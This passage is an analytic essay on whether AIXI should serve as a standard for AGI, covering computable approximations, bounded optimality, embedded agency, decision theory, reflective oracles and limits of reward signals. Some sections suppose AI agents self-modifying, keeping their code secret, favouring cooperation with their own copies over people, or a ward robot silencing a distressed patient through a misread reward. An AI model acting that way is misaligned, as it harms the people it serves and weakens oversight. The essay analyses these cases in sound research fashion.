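Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI in his founding paper of 2000. This version, AIXI*tl*, chooses between candidate programs that have at most length $l$ and run for at most time $t$ per cycle. In every cycle, each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

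A candidate could be chosen because it overestimates its reward, so AIXI*tl* first searches all possible proofs up to some length $l_P$. It keeps a candidate only if it finds a proof that the candidate's estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits for which the search finds such a proof. The guarantee doesn't cover programs without one, even excellent ones.

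The proof search takes time on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, but it runs only once. Each cycle after that takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps. Even if candidates are limited to 100 bits, far too short for any useful software, there are about $10^{30}$ of them. A computer that could finish $10^{18}$ candidates per second would need around 40,000 years for a single cycle, and each additional bit would double that time.

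With the ban on exaggeration, more computation does always help in one sense. Genewein and colleagues mention algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. In a design like AIXI*tl*, that guarantee covers the reward the agent can promise, not its actual score. In the trap example, suppose an agent counts only the rewards from worlds it has considered, using the undivided weights. With 5 cycles to live, the reward it can promise rises from 0.625 at 3 bits to 0.8125 at 4 bits and 0.859 at 5 bits, but its actual score falls from 0.859 to 0.8125 before returning to 0.859.

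### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different ideal in 1995, which starts from the machine an agent actually has. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P_M} V(p, M, E)$$

Here $P_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(p, M, E)$ is the expected score when $M$ runs program $p$ in the environments $E$. The environment keeps running while the machine calculates, so a program that takes too long over a decision loses points.

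This ideal doesn't conflict with "ought implies can", because a machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best. AIXI*tl* doesn't meet this ideal on its own hardware, because it uses about $2^l$ times as much computing time as it allows any of its candidates.

AIXI still has a possible role, because someone has to choose $E$. If $E$ is the universal mixture, a bounded optimal agent becomes AIXI when the machine's limits are removed. But the best program for a small machine may work nothing like AIXI. In the original two-button example with a lifetime of 100 cycles, the rule "press B once, then keep to the better button" earns 59.6, the same as AIXI. A machine can follow this rule without planning or representing any worlds.

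The rule works because someone else did the calculation beforehand. This is the main weakness of bounded optimality, since it moves the hard problem from the agent to its designers, who rarely have a way to find the best program or recognise it. Russell and Subramanian responded with a looser standard, which a program meets if it performs as well as the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. Even so, bounded optimality is a more reasonable norm for an AGI than imitating AIXI as closely as possible, because it is based on the results of the whole program rather than its resemblance to an ideal that assumes unlimited time.

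### Facts an agent hasn't had time to work out

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that Solomonoff's theory is an unrealistic model of reasoning with limited resources because it leaves out logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. For example, the definition of π determines whether its trillionth decimal digit is a 7, so an ideal reasoner gives that claim a probability of 0 or 1. Someone without time to calculate the digit can sensibly give it a probability of one in ten.

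AIXI is uncertain about which program generates its percepts, but never about what a given program will output. An AGI could know which program it faces and still be unable to finish running it. If the program has run for a billion steps without stopping, the AGI needs a probability that the program will ever stop, and AIXI's theory doesn't supply one. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this gap in 2016 with logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices for mathematical statements. The prices change so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

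Cole Wyeth thinks Demski is probably right about Solomonoff's theory but doesn't regard this as a criticism of the framework. He replies that practical approximations have to deal with limited computation anyway, while AIXI is a valuable "limit point". He doubts that understanding an early superintelligence will require knowing exactly how it copes with its computational limits, and he isn't convinced that logical induction will last.

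His reply is fair if AIXI is meant to describe what increasingly good approximations converge to. It gives less support to AIXI as a standard for behavior, because agents that converge to the same limit can behave very differently along the way. Theorems about AIXI also don't automatically hold for its approximations, so researchers have to prove them again for each design.

### From Monte Carlo search to trained predictors

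The best-known early attempt to build something like AIXI dates from 2011, when Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and two others replaced the universal prior with a mixture of simple models that predict the next bit from a limited stretch of recent history. Their agent used Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures at random and spends more samples on promising ones, instead of searching the full expectimax tree. Without being given the rules, it learned several small games, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. Its mixture left out any world where something important had happened further back than the stretch of history the models used.

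More recent work uses neural networks to approximate the prior. Suppose that 80% of the sequences in a training set consist of ones forever, and the other 20% have ten ones and then zeros. A network trained to minimise its average prediction error, scored as $-\log_2 p$, should give a probability of 0.8 to another 1 after ten ones. Bayes's rule gives the same answer, though nobody programmed the network to apply it. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine, so that short programs accounted for more of the data. In theory, a sufficiently powerful network trained perfectly on unlimited data of this kind would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's method.

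Genewein and colleagues cite follow-up work from 2026 for the view that training a huge model on internet text also approximates universal prediction, and that the approximation improves with scale. They think these arguments lend some support to the idea that current methods could go a long way towards general intelligence, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also list practical weaknesses of current models, including continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The training data now act as the prior, so the people who collect the data choose the prior, which in Solomonoff's theory is set by the reference machine.

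An agent that predicts well on average can still act badly, because the average can hide serious mistakes in rare situations. If a situation occurs in one training sequence in a million, an extra error of 20 bits there adds only 0.00002 bits to the average error per sequence. But an agent that acts on the predictions may bring about that situation, or keep returning to it.

Learning from other people's behaviour can also mislead an agent about its own options. Genewein and colleagues note that observing others may not provide the causal information needed to make decisions. Suppose a predictor learns the two-button game from records of players who could see which world they were in. They pressed B only in world 2, so every recorded press of B earned 1. The predictor will correctly predict a reward of 1 whenever one of these players presses B. But an agent that cannot see which world it is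 in and uses this prediction to choose its own action will press B and get nothing 80% of the time. AIXI avoids this mistake because its programs take actions as free inputs.

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely current agents' decisions match what AIXI's theory recommends, whether those agents use added planning software or further training with rewards.

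## Does the standard apply to an agent that is part of its own world?

Even with unlimited computing power, a real AGI would differ from AIXI, because AIXI's formula places the agent outside its environment. The two exchange only actions and percepts, as when someone plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because it treats its own policy as something no event in the world can overwrite.

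A real AGI would be an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the world it reasons about. Its computer could overheat, someone could alter its program, and other agents could read that program. None of this passes through the two channels in AIXI's model.

### Damage to the agent's own machine

The best-known worry is that AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it to see what happens. None of its hypotheses describes a world in which crushing that computer changes how it chooses its later actions. Fox notes in *Anvil Problem* that this lack of a self-model may be a harmless simplification in an abstract theory, but that researchers working on a future AGI need to understand how it would analyse and modify itself.

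Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. One argument for this is that people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and still mostly avoided destroying their brains. Critics answer that people feel pain, and that those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth accepts that designers should give the agent something similar, such as a lower reward whenever its body is in danger. The agent could learn from this signal before it understood what the signal meant.

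Whether AIXI avoids its own death also depends on how the designers scale the rewards, because it counts the end of its percepts as zero reward from then on. It tends to avoid an ending it can foresee if rewards run from 0 to 1, and to seek one if they run from −1 to 0. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death on its actual path shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem more clearly with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation can flip bits in its computer. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 for staying outside a contaminated room, 1 for entering and cleaning it, and 0 for entering and doing anything else. In half of all visits, radiation replaces the command to clean with a different one, so entering is worth 0.5 on average.

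AIXI correctly learns that cleaning earns 1 and other commands earn 0, so it plans to go in and clean, and expects a reward of 1. It still expects 1 after a thousand visits that average 0.5, because it treats each wrong command as a free choice that it need not repeat. Hutter's theorem that AIXI learns what its own behaviour earns does not help, because the theorem assumes that the agent carries out its own policy.

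Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, "hardened AIXI", that disregards the recorded commands. It works out from its percepts which commands it would have chosen and gives those to its hypotheses instead. Its record then contains a thousand decisions to clean, half of which earned nothing, so it values entering at 0.5 and stays outside. Wyeth proved that this works for any computable rule $f$ by which the world corrupts actions:

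$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The hardened agent $\pi_{\text{off}}$ (left) acts in world $\mu$ while $f$ corrupts its actions. It earns the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI (right) acting without interference in a world $\mu_f$ whose rules include the corruption.

Engineers could tamper harmlessly with such an agent's hardware before giving it any power. The agent would learn that physical interference disrupts its actions, and could infer that dropping an anvil on the hardware would disrupt them permanently. This is a reasonable answer to the anvil problem, but it requires careful early training. The proof also covers only the exact agent, not its approximations.

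### Could AIXI conclude that its choices don't matter?

In a 2011 post on "AIXI and existential despair", Christiano argued that learning physics could make AIXI behave erratically. Suppose one program simulates the whole physical world, including AIXI's computer, and ignores the action it receives as input, because the simulated computer produces the same action anyway. Another program simulates the same world but replaces the computer's output with the input, and needs extra bits to specify where to make the replacement. If AIXI favours the shorter program, it concludes that its choices have no effect. Its behaviour would then depend on whatever far-fetched hypotheses remain in which its choices still have some effect.

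Wyeth replies that AIXI does not need a physical explanation of its actions, since every program receives them as input. A purely physical program would have to predict everything the agent sees itself do. If it gave each of these events a probability of 0.99, it would lose about 145 bits over 10,000 cycles, which would more than cancel the advantage of being 100 bits shorter. No program can simulate the exact, uncomputable AIXI perfectly, so some loss of this kind is likely. The reply is weaker for an AGI on an ordinary computer, because a program could in principle reproduce all of the AGI's choices without error.

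He also expects the hypotheses in which nothing matters to cancel out. Even if they hold 99% of the probability, they add the same amount to the score of every action, so the choice depends on the remaining 1%. That is correct, but Christiano is worried about that 1%. Nobody has calculated the program lengths that determine whether it consists mainly of ordinary physics or of far-fetched alternatives.

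### When others can read the agent's code

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a game that AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, can never win. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014), he describes a robot with cargo worth \$1 and a second robot, Omega, with cargo worth \$100. Omega lacks the computing power to simulate the first robot, so it reads the first eight registers of that robot's memory and trades only if they contain a simple program that will drop the \$1 cargo on the next step and then wait.

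A small hard-coded program wins the \$100, but a robot running AIXI*tl* never does, however many rounds it plays. Winning requires AIXI*tl* to rewrite its own program, but it controls only the register that holds its next action.

In Soares's other game, which doesn't require anyone to read code, both robots get 2 if they cooperate. The first robot can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after an intensive calculation that heats up its computer. If a wary Omega detects the heat, it defects and both get 1. The first robot should therefore cooperate without thinking too hard, but AIXI*tl* runs through its enormous list of programs in every cycle.

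Designers could connect the agent's output to its own program. Soares points out that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl* and the theorems about AIXI would no longer apply. The agent might replace itself with a program that doesn't model the world.

Wyeth thinks such situations almost never arise. He compares the trading game to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern, a test that most people would fail too. The comparison is less reassuring for an AGI, because whoever runs its software can read and copy it. Wyeth once suggested that an inner AIXI-like system could choose the thoughts of an outer one, but he has dropped the idea. He no longer believes AIXI's theory can directly address how to ration thought, because an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a notepad.

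Wyeth also concedes that AIXI does not model self-improvement. The model assumes that the agent will always be AIXI, and an optimal agent has nothing to improve. He regards safe self-improvement as a separate problem that people may not face until AI exceeds human ability. One reader objected that software at about human level could already work on its own successors. If so, an AGI might have to decide early on whether to rewrite itself, a decision the original model doesn't cover.

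### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing \$1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99% of the time puts \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000 = \$11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The boxes' contents are already fixed, so taking both always yields \$1,000 more. Under functional decision theory, developed by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its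 decision procedure everywhere, including in the predictor's model of it, and so takes one box.

Wyeth classes AIXI as a causal decision theorist, since choosing an action does not change the weights of its hypotheses. But AIXI might still take one box in Newcomb's problem if it played many rounds and saw the contents only after choosing. Once it had tried both options, a short program that usually pays \$1,000,000 for one box and \$1,000 for two would fit its experience well. It could not use such a program if it saw the contents first, because its programs cannot make a percept depend on a later action.

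Yudkowsky warns that another superintelligence could exploit an AGI that uses causal decision theory, for instance by credibly threatening to destroy them both unless the AGI complies. Wyeth answers that the AGI could keep its code secret or build a successor that nobody can exploit. But then an agent following AIXI's rule would have good reason to stop following it, and AIXI cannot consider doing so because it assumes that it will never change.

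He also suggests that a causal agent will often do what functional decision theory recommends. A predictor usually has to run an agent's program to predict its choice, so the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If each is equally likely, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to fill the real box with \$1,000,000, while taking both has a 50% chance of gaining an extra \$1,000. However, this calculation works only if a simulated agent's goal includes the original's money. AIXI maximizes its own expected rewards, and a simulated AIXI might receive none.

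Wyeth accepts that causal agents do badly in some worlds where others can analyse their code without running it. He thinks that designing an agent for such a world is engineering rather than decision theory, and he knows of no precise formulation of functional decision theory. The lack of a precise formulation is a fair criticism of functional decision theory, but treating these worlds as engineering problems limits AIXI's use as a standard to worlds that respond only to what an agent does.

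### Why AIXI cannot expect to meet another AIXI

When two AIXIs interact, each becomes part of the other's environment. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so neither has a hypothesis that describes the other exactly. The usual guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict its percepts therefore no longer applies.

Game theorists face the same difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, which means they give positive probability to the way the others actually play. It is hard to find a broad class of strategies that meets this condition. If players give positive probability to every strategy in some class, the best response to their beliefs may lie outside the class. Adding that response changes the beliefs, and therefore the best response,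 which may again lie outside.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state the requirement precisely. Let $\sigma_i^\pi$ be the environment that player $i$ really faces, made up of the game and the other players. Let $\xi_i$ be the player's beliefs about it, and $\mathcal{P}$ the class of strategies. For every player, whatever strategies from $\mathcal{P}$ the others use, the class must satisfy

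$$\sigma_i^\pi \ll \xi_i \quad \text{and} \quad \pi^*_{\xi_i} \in \mathcal{P}$$

The first part means that the player gives positive probability to everything that has positive probability in the real environment. The second means that some best strategy under the player's beliefs is in the class. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium meets both conditions, but then the players have nothing to learn about each other.

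### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, supplied the tool that solves this problem, the reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee later used for AIQI. Each question to the oracle names a number $p$ and a program $M$, which may use random bits and consult the oracle itself, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$:

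$$O(M,p) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } P(M^O = 1) > p \\ \text{no} & \text{if } P(M^O = 0) > 1-p \\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M^O$ is the program with access to the oracle.

The oracle must be able to randomise because some programs do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither of the first two conditions then holds, so the oracle may answer randomly.

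An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions A and B. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be their expected values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(Q_A - Q_B)$, with $p$ set to 1/2. The answer is yes if A is better, no if B is better, and may be random if they are equal. The agent is now a program with an oracle, which is the kind of program such agents can reason about. As MIRI puts it, AIXI can then entertain hypotheses about itself and its copies.

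Matching pennies shows how this ends the regress. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the oracle made the first player always show heads, the second would show tails, and heads would no longer be the first player's best choice. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time. Each player is then indifferent between heads and tails, which allows the oracle to randomise.

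MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein had used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, that work did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version. Their 2025 paper gives the missing proof, using a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. Players who know the game they are repeating and maximise expected reward under such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, so that no player could gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by being the only one to switch strategy.

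Players who don't know the game need Thompson sampling to get the same result. They pick a world at random according to its current probability, act for a while as though it were the real one, and then pick again. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate these agents more and more closely.

This repair keeps AIXI's norm of maximising expected reward and extends it to worlds that contain equals. It doesn't settle how those equals ought to treat each other. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

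| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | You get 0, other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, other gets 0 | 1 each |

If two players repeat this game forever, always defecting is a Nash equilibrium. So is cooperating until the other player defects, provided that both care enough about the future. Players who come close to an equilibrium could therefore do either. There are also many reflective oracles, with no agreed way to choose among them. One might lead two drivers to keep left and another to keep right. The theory assumes that all the players share the same oracle, so in a group of AGIs, the designers' choice of oracle would matter in much the same way as the choice of reference machine does for a single agent.

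### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to place AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It still maximises reward, but it also treats its actions as evidence about which world it is in, so it reasons more like an evidential decision theorist.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a simple world where each percept repeats the agent's latest action, a 0 or a 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this pattern because its beliefs always give this world some weight. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1. Its universal prior is a semimeasure, which means its probabilities can add up to less than one. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one restores learning in deterministic worlds.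 The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy. It predicts how it will behave later and picks the best action now given that prediction, instead of searching through all its future choices. Its guarantees assume that its possible policies include the one it actually follows, and reflective oracles can provide a class that meets this condition.

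Wyeth objects to a further assumption, which he thinks nearly assumes the conclusion. In his example, an agent stands on one island and wants to reach another. Staying is worth 0.8, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim and is sure that it will. An agent that thinks it has a 25% chance of letting itself sink values jumping at only 0.75, so it stays and never discovers that it would have swum.

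The same self-doubt would have helped the robot in the contaminated room. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally in deterministic worlds, but he later marked the theorem as broken. How much an AGI ought to trust its future self is therefore unresolved. Neither joint AIXI nor Self-AIXI specifies how several agents should treat one another.

### Cooperation between similar agents

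Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, do offer such a rule. Each hypothesis their agents consider describes a whole universe, including the agent itself and everyone else. An agent that learns something about itself therefore also learns about others that resemble it, such as copies of the same AI model.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $p$. Cooperating is worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p)$. Cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71, so two identical copies that recognise each other will cooperate. A causal agent defects even against its twin, because defecting gains it 2 points if the twin cooperates and 1 point if the twin defects. Causal decision theorists would object that an agent's choice to cooperate may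 be evidence that the other player will cooperate without changing what that player does.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor justifies expecting agents to be similar. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes little more, whereas describing two unrelated agents of the same complexity takes 2,000. A universal prior over universes therefore assigns more probability to universes with similar agents. The researchers use reflective oracles to ensure that the agents' hypotheses include the real universe.

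Under that assumption, they proved that the agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. But those beliefs may be wrong about choices the agents never make. The theory keeps AIXI's aim of maximising reward but replaces causal reasoning with evidential reasoning. It implies that an AGI should cooperate with those who are likely to choose as it does, which gives it more reason to cooperate with its copies than with people whose decisions have little in common with its own.

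### An agent that can never fit the world in its head

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, make a more radical change. Their agent is a finite pattern within a larger computation, like a group of cells in Conway's Game of Life. Its memory is part of the world's state, so the world is always larger than anything it can store. In this setting, an external reward is optional. The proposed goal is "interactivity":

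$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Here $K(\text{future})$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future inputs and outputs, and the second term is their complexity given the past ones. An agent that outputs zeros forever scores close to zero because its future is simple. Random noise also scores close to zero because the past doesn't help to predict it. To score high, an agent's behaviour must be complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal for a practical version of this goal based on prediction errors.

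Unlike AIXI, this accounts for limited memory, but it replaces AIXI's norm instead of repairing it. Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, though they call the claim speculative. Even if true, it would not by itself show that an AGI ought to pursue interactivity. In their experiment, each agent observed only its own actions. A deep linear network kept up a high score by producing slowly changing waves, while a network with the more usual nonlinear units collapsed. The successful agent affected nothing outside itself and had no other agents to treat well or badly.

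## Can a reward signal say what an AGI ought to value?

AIXI maximises reward, so an AGI ought to approximate it only if reward reflects everything that matters. Reward might fail to do this because no stream of numbers can represent the right preferences, or because a suitable stream exists but people can't supply it.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals it holds for.

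They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, and of lotteries over histories, that doesn't depend on which environment the agent faces. Their first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness (the ranking compares any two lotteries), transitivity (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C), independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one keeps their order) and continuity (no outcome is so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else).

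These conditions, which guarantee a utility function $u$ over histories, are also enough to guarantee suitable rewards, provided that each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for a new experience $t$ after history $h$ is then the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(ht) - u(h)$$

If each reward is the change in utility, the rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. For example, if utility starts at 0, rises to 3, falls to 2 and ends at 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. An agent that maximises expected total reward therefore also maximises expected final utility.

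Engineers usually want a simpler reward, a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Each experience $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and putting $t$ before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by $\gamma(t)$. If one future is better than another by 10 and $\gamma(t)$ is 0.9, it is better by 9 after $t$. So an experience can shrink the difference between two futures, even to zero, but cannot reverse which is better.

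Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ represent them through

$$u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $th$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

In ordinary life, the past often changes which future is better. Suppose a patient needs one dose of drug A and one of drug B, one in the morning and the other in the evening. The order doesn't matter, but two doses of the same drug are dangerous. A nursing robot receives a reward that depends only on the time of day and the drug it has just given.

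In the evening, the robot has to earn more for giving whichever of A or B it didn't give in the morning. The reward can't do this, because it doesn't depend on what happened in the morning.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", in which an agent passes through two states and must choose a different action in each. Any Markov reward that makes both correct policies optimal also makes both incorrect ones optimal. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any direction but must keep to it.

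Tasks with no suitable Markov reward are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings, some of the tasks had no such reward. They also proved that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward. Starting from preferences over histories, as Bowling and colleagues do, avoids this problem when all five conditions hold, because the same reward then works in every environment.

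AIXI avoids the "exclusive or" problem because its reward is part of a percept, and a percept may depend on the whole history. The robot can receive 1 in the evening if the second drug differs from the first, and 0 otherwise. Wyeth and Hutter note that results about the reward hypothesis typically rely on Markov assumptions that don't apply to AIXI. They think its discounted rewards can potentially encode "essentially arbitrary tasks".

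Giving a reward rule a small memory often lets it express orderings that it otherwise couldn't. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which add such a memory, can express the "exclusive or" ordering. So can linear temporal logic, a language for rules such as "eventually reach A". But when neither the agent nor its world is random, a rule in this logic can only separate policies that satisfy it from those that don't, so it can't rank three policies as good, better and best.

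Rewards that depend on the whole history must be defined over a very large number of histories. Even with only four combinations of action and percept per cycle, there are about a trillion histories of 20 cycles, which is one reason Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside. AIXI's usual bounds on reward also limit what the signal can express. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, rewards after cycle 1,000 make up about 0.004% of the largest possible total. A designer who cares equally about early and late events would need a different discount.

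### What a longer memory doesn't fix

A utility function can represent ordinary caution about risk. For example, someone might prefer saving 40 people for certain to an even chance of saving 100 or nobody. If their utility is the square root of the number saved, the certain option is worth about 6.3 and the gamble 5.

The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of preferences in 1953 that is harder to represent. Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. If $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the utilities of the three amounts, the first preference requires $0.11u_1 > 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0$ and the second requires the reverse inequality. These people violate independence, so no rewards based only on the money can represent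 their preferences.

Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave when pursuing them. Their theorem presumes that goals can be expressed rationally. But some people keep Allais's preferences even after hearing the argument against them, because they think certainty matters in itself. A defender of the hypothesis could count disappointment as part of the outcome, so that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just having nothing. This works, but if a defender can redescribe outcomes whenever preferences violate a condition, the hypothesis no longer rules anything out.

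Limits on averages also violate independence. Suppose a city limits a robot taxi to an average of one unit of noise per trip. The quiet route earns 1 and makes one unit of noise, while the loud route earns 3 and makes two, so the taxi should take the quiet route. Now suppose a coin toss cancels half of all trips, and a cancelled trip earns nothing and makes no noise. The loud route now meets the limit and earns an average of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the quiet route, so the taxi should switch. Making rewards depend on history doesn't help, because the city's limit covers trips that might have happened as well as those that did. Bowling and colleagues conclude from a similar example that such constrained objectives can fall outside their notion of a goal. The city could avoid the problem by limiting the noise of each trip or charging for each unit of noise.

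Completeness is a strong demand too. A person may be unable to rank a just decision against a merciful one without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other, but the person may still be unable to rank them after that improvement. Numerical rewards can't represent this. If the just decision scores 5.001 and the merciful one 5, the agent picks the just one as confidently as if the gap were a thousand. An agent does have to do something, as defenders can point out, but it could ask someone or keep both options open, and the difference of 0.001 gives it little reason to do either.

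Other preferences violate continuity. Suppose designers want a taxi's safety to take strict priority over punctuality. If the taxi's reward is −10 million for a death and +1 for each minute saved, it will accept a risk of death of up to one in 10 million to save a minute. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never reduces it to zero. In 1953, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed how to represent such preferences with a list of utilities that the agent compares in order, so that the second matters only if the first are equal. But every trip carries some risk, so a taxi that followed this rule would never make one. For most purposes, a large but finite penalty seems closer to what people want.

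A reward can less easily capture duties about how to reach an outcome. A history includes the agent's actions, so a reward can penalise lying as well as bad results. But if each lie lowers the reward by 1, an AGI that expects someone to trick it into five lies tomorrow should tell one lie today to prevent them. Many people who think lying is wrong would disagree. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the penalty for tomorrow's lies rises by the same factor.

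Defenders can usually find a more elaborate ranking of histories that gives the right answer, for instance by putting much more weight on earlier lies. Philosophers call this consequentialising. But designers need to know what the duty requires before they can choose the ranking, so that knowledge can't come from the reward.

Fairness may also require leaving a choice to chance. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Rewards that depend on history have the same limitation, because the expected reward of a random choice is an average over the options, and at least one option must do as well as the average. If two patients need the last dose of a medicine equally, an agent that chooses between them at random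 can't expect to earn more than it could by deliberately picking one. Designers can get around this by having the agent toss a physical coin and rewarding it only if it follows the result.

Rewards also can't depend on what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. If nobody asks a question, an AGI that would have answered honestly has the same history as one that would have lied. One of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is a task of this kind, where two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good. Someone choosing which of the two AGIs to trust would reject that assumption.

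### Filling in the reward from examples

Even a goal that fits the reward hypothesis perfectly must still be conveyed to the agent. AIXI observes its rewards but not the rule that produces them, so it relies on its prior to generalize from them to new situations.

Suppose a nurse rewards a robot after each night on a hospital ward. Two rules fit the rewards from the first 1,000 nights equally well. Under one, the robot earns a reward when the ward is silent, and under the other, when no patient is in distress. The next night, a patient calls for help. The robot can shut the door, which makes the ward silent, or fetch the nurse, which ends the distress but wakes everyone.

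If the program containing the silence rule is 10 bits shorter than the one containing the distress rule, it starts with 1,024 times as much weight. The 1,000 nights leave that ratio unchanged, because both programs predicted every reward. The robot is therefore about 99.9% sure that it should shut the door. It would be just as sure that it should fetch the nurse if it used a reference machine on which the distress rule was 10 bits shorter.

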